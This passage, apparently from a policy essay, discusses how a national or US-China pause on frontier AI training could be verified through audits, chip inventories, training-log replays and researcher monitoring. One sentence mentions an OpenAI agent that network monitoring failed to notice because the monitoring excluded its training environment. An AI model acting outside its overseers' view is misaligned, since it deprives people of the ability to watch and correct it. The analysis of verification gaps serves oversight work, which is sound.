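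A national pause is much easier to verify, because investigators can demand records and employees can report what they see. The White House's SI Force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim and colleagues). Auditors could compare a company's electricity bills, chip purchases and training logs, and ask why any chips have no recorded use. City bans show how such audits can fail. The New Orleans audit counted only the searches that police had reported. OpenAI had a similar gap in September, when the network monitoring that should have noticed the agent excluded that training environment. Auditors who check only what the company monitors will miss the same things.

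An agreement between the United States and China needs all of this inside a rival's territory. The precedents are mixed but not hopeless. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors at each other's factories and destroyed almost 2,700 missiles within four years. The treaty lasted until 2019. But AI chips are much smaller than missiles and harder to count.

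Inspectors would start with the stock of chips. Each country would declare its data centres, and the other would compare the list with sales records, electricity use and satellite pictures. But the sales records are poor. Estimates of smuggled chips alone are uncertain by more than a million H100-equivalents, over 150 times the number needed for a hidden run of 10²⁶ operations spread over a year. Sellers cannot resolve this uncertainty. Hashim and colleagues report that Senator Elizabeth Warren has challenged the claim by Nvidia's Jensen Huang that he "counted every one" of the chips his company shipped to Megaspeed.

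Inspectors would next have to check what the declared chips are doing. Under one proposed method, the operator saves copies of a model at regular intervals during training, along with the data it used. Inspectors rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and see whether they get the same result. If the logged work does not account for all the hours the chips were running, the operator has to explain the remaining hours. This works well for pretraining but less well for reinforcement learning, in which the chips spend much of their time generating answers, as they do when they serve customers. That makes Kaplan's objection harder to answer, since a limit on loss would encourage the kind of training that inspectors would find harder to recognise.

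A limit of 10²⁶ operations would not have stopped most of this year's Claude models. The treaty draft's limit of 10²⁴ would have stopped nearly any serious attempt. But 750 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could exceed it in under six weeks, and a data centre of that size can serve Chinese customers today without a licence. The draft therefore tries to cover clusters as small as 16 H100s, which would need about five years to reach the cap. That is a sensible safety margin, but inspection would be an enormous task because 16 chips fit in two ordinary servers.

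Research is the hardest part to check, because a better training method may exist only in a notebook or a conversation, yet it can make any cap too high. Inspectors could interview scientists, protect whistleblowers and watch what leading researchers publish or suddenly stop publishing. Outsiders exposed most of the known breaches of city bans, but they could publish in a free press. Representative Ro Khanna has asked for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" (Roll Call), which is less than the treaty draft would require. Such an agreement would slow nobody at first, but it would give each side some practice in inspecting the other's data centres, which a later pause would need.
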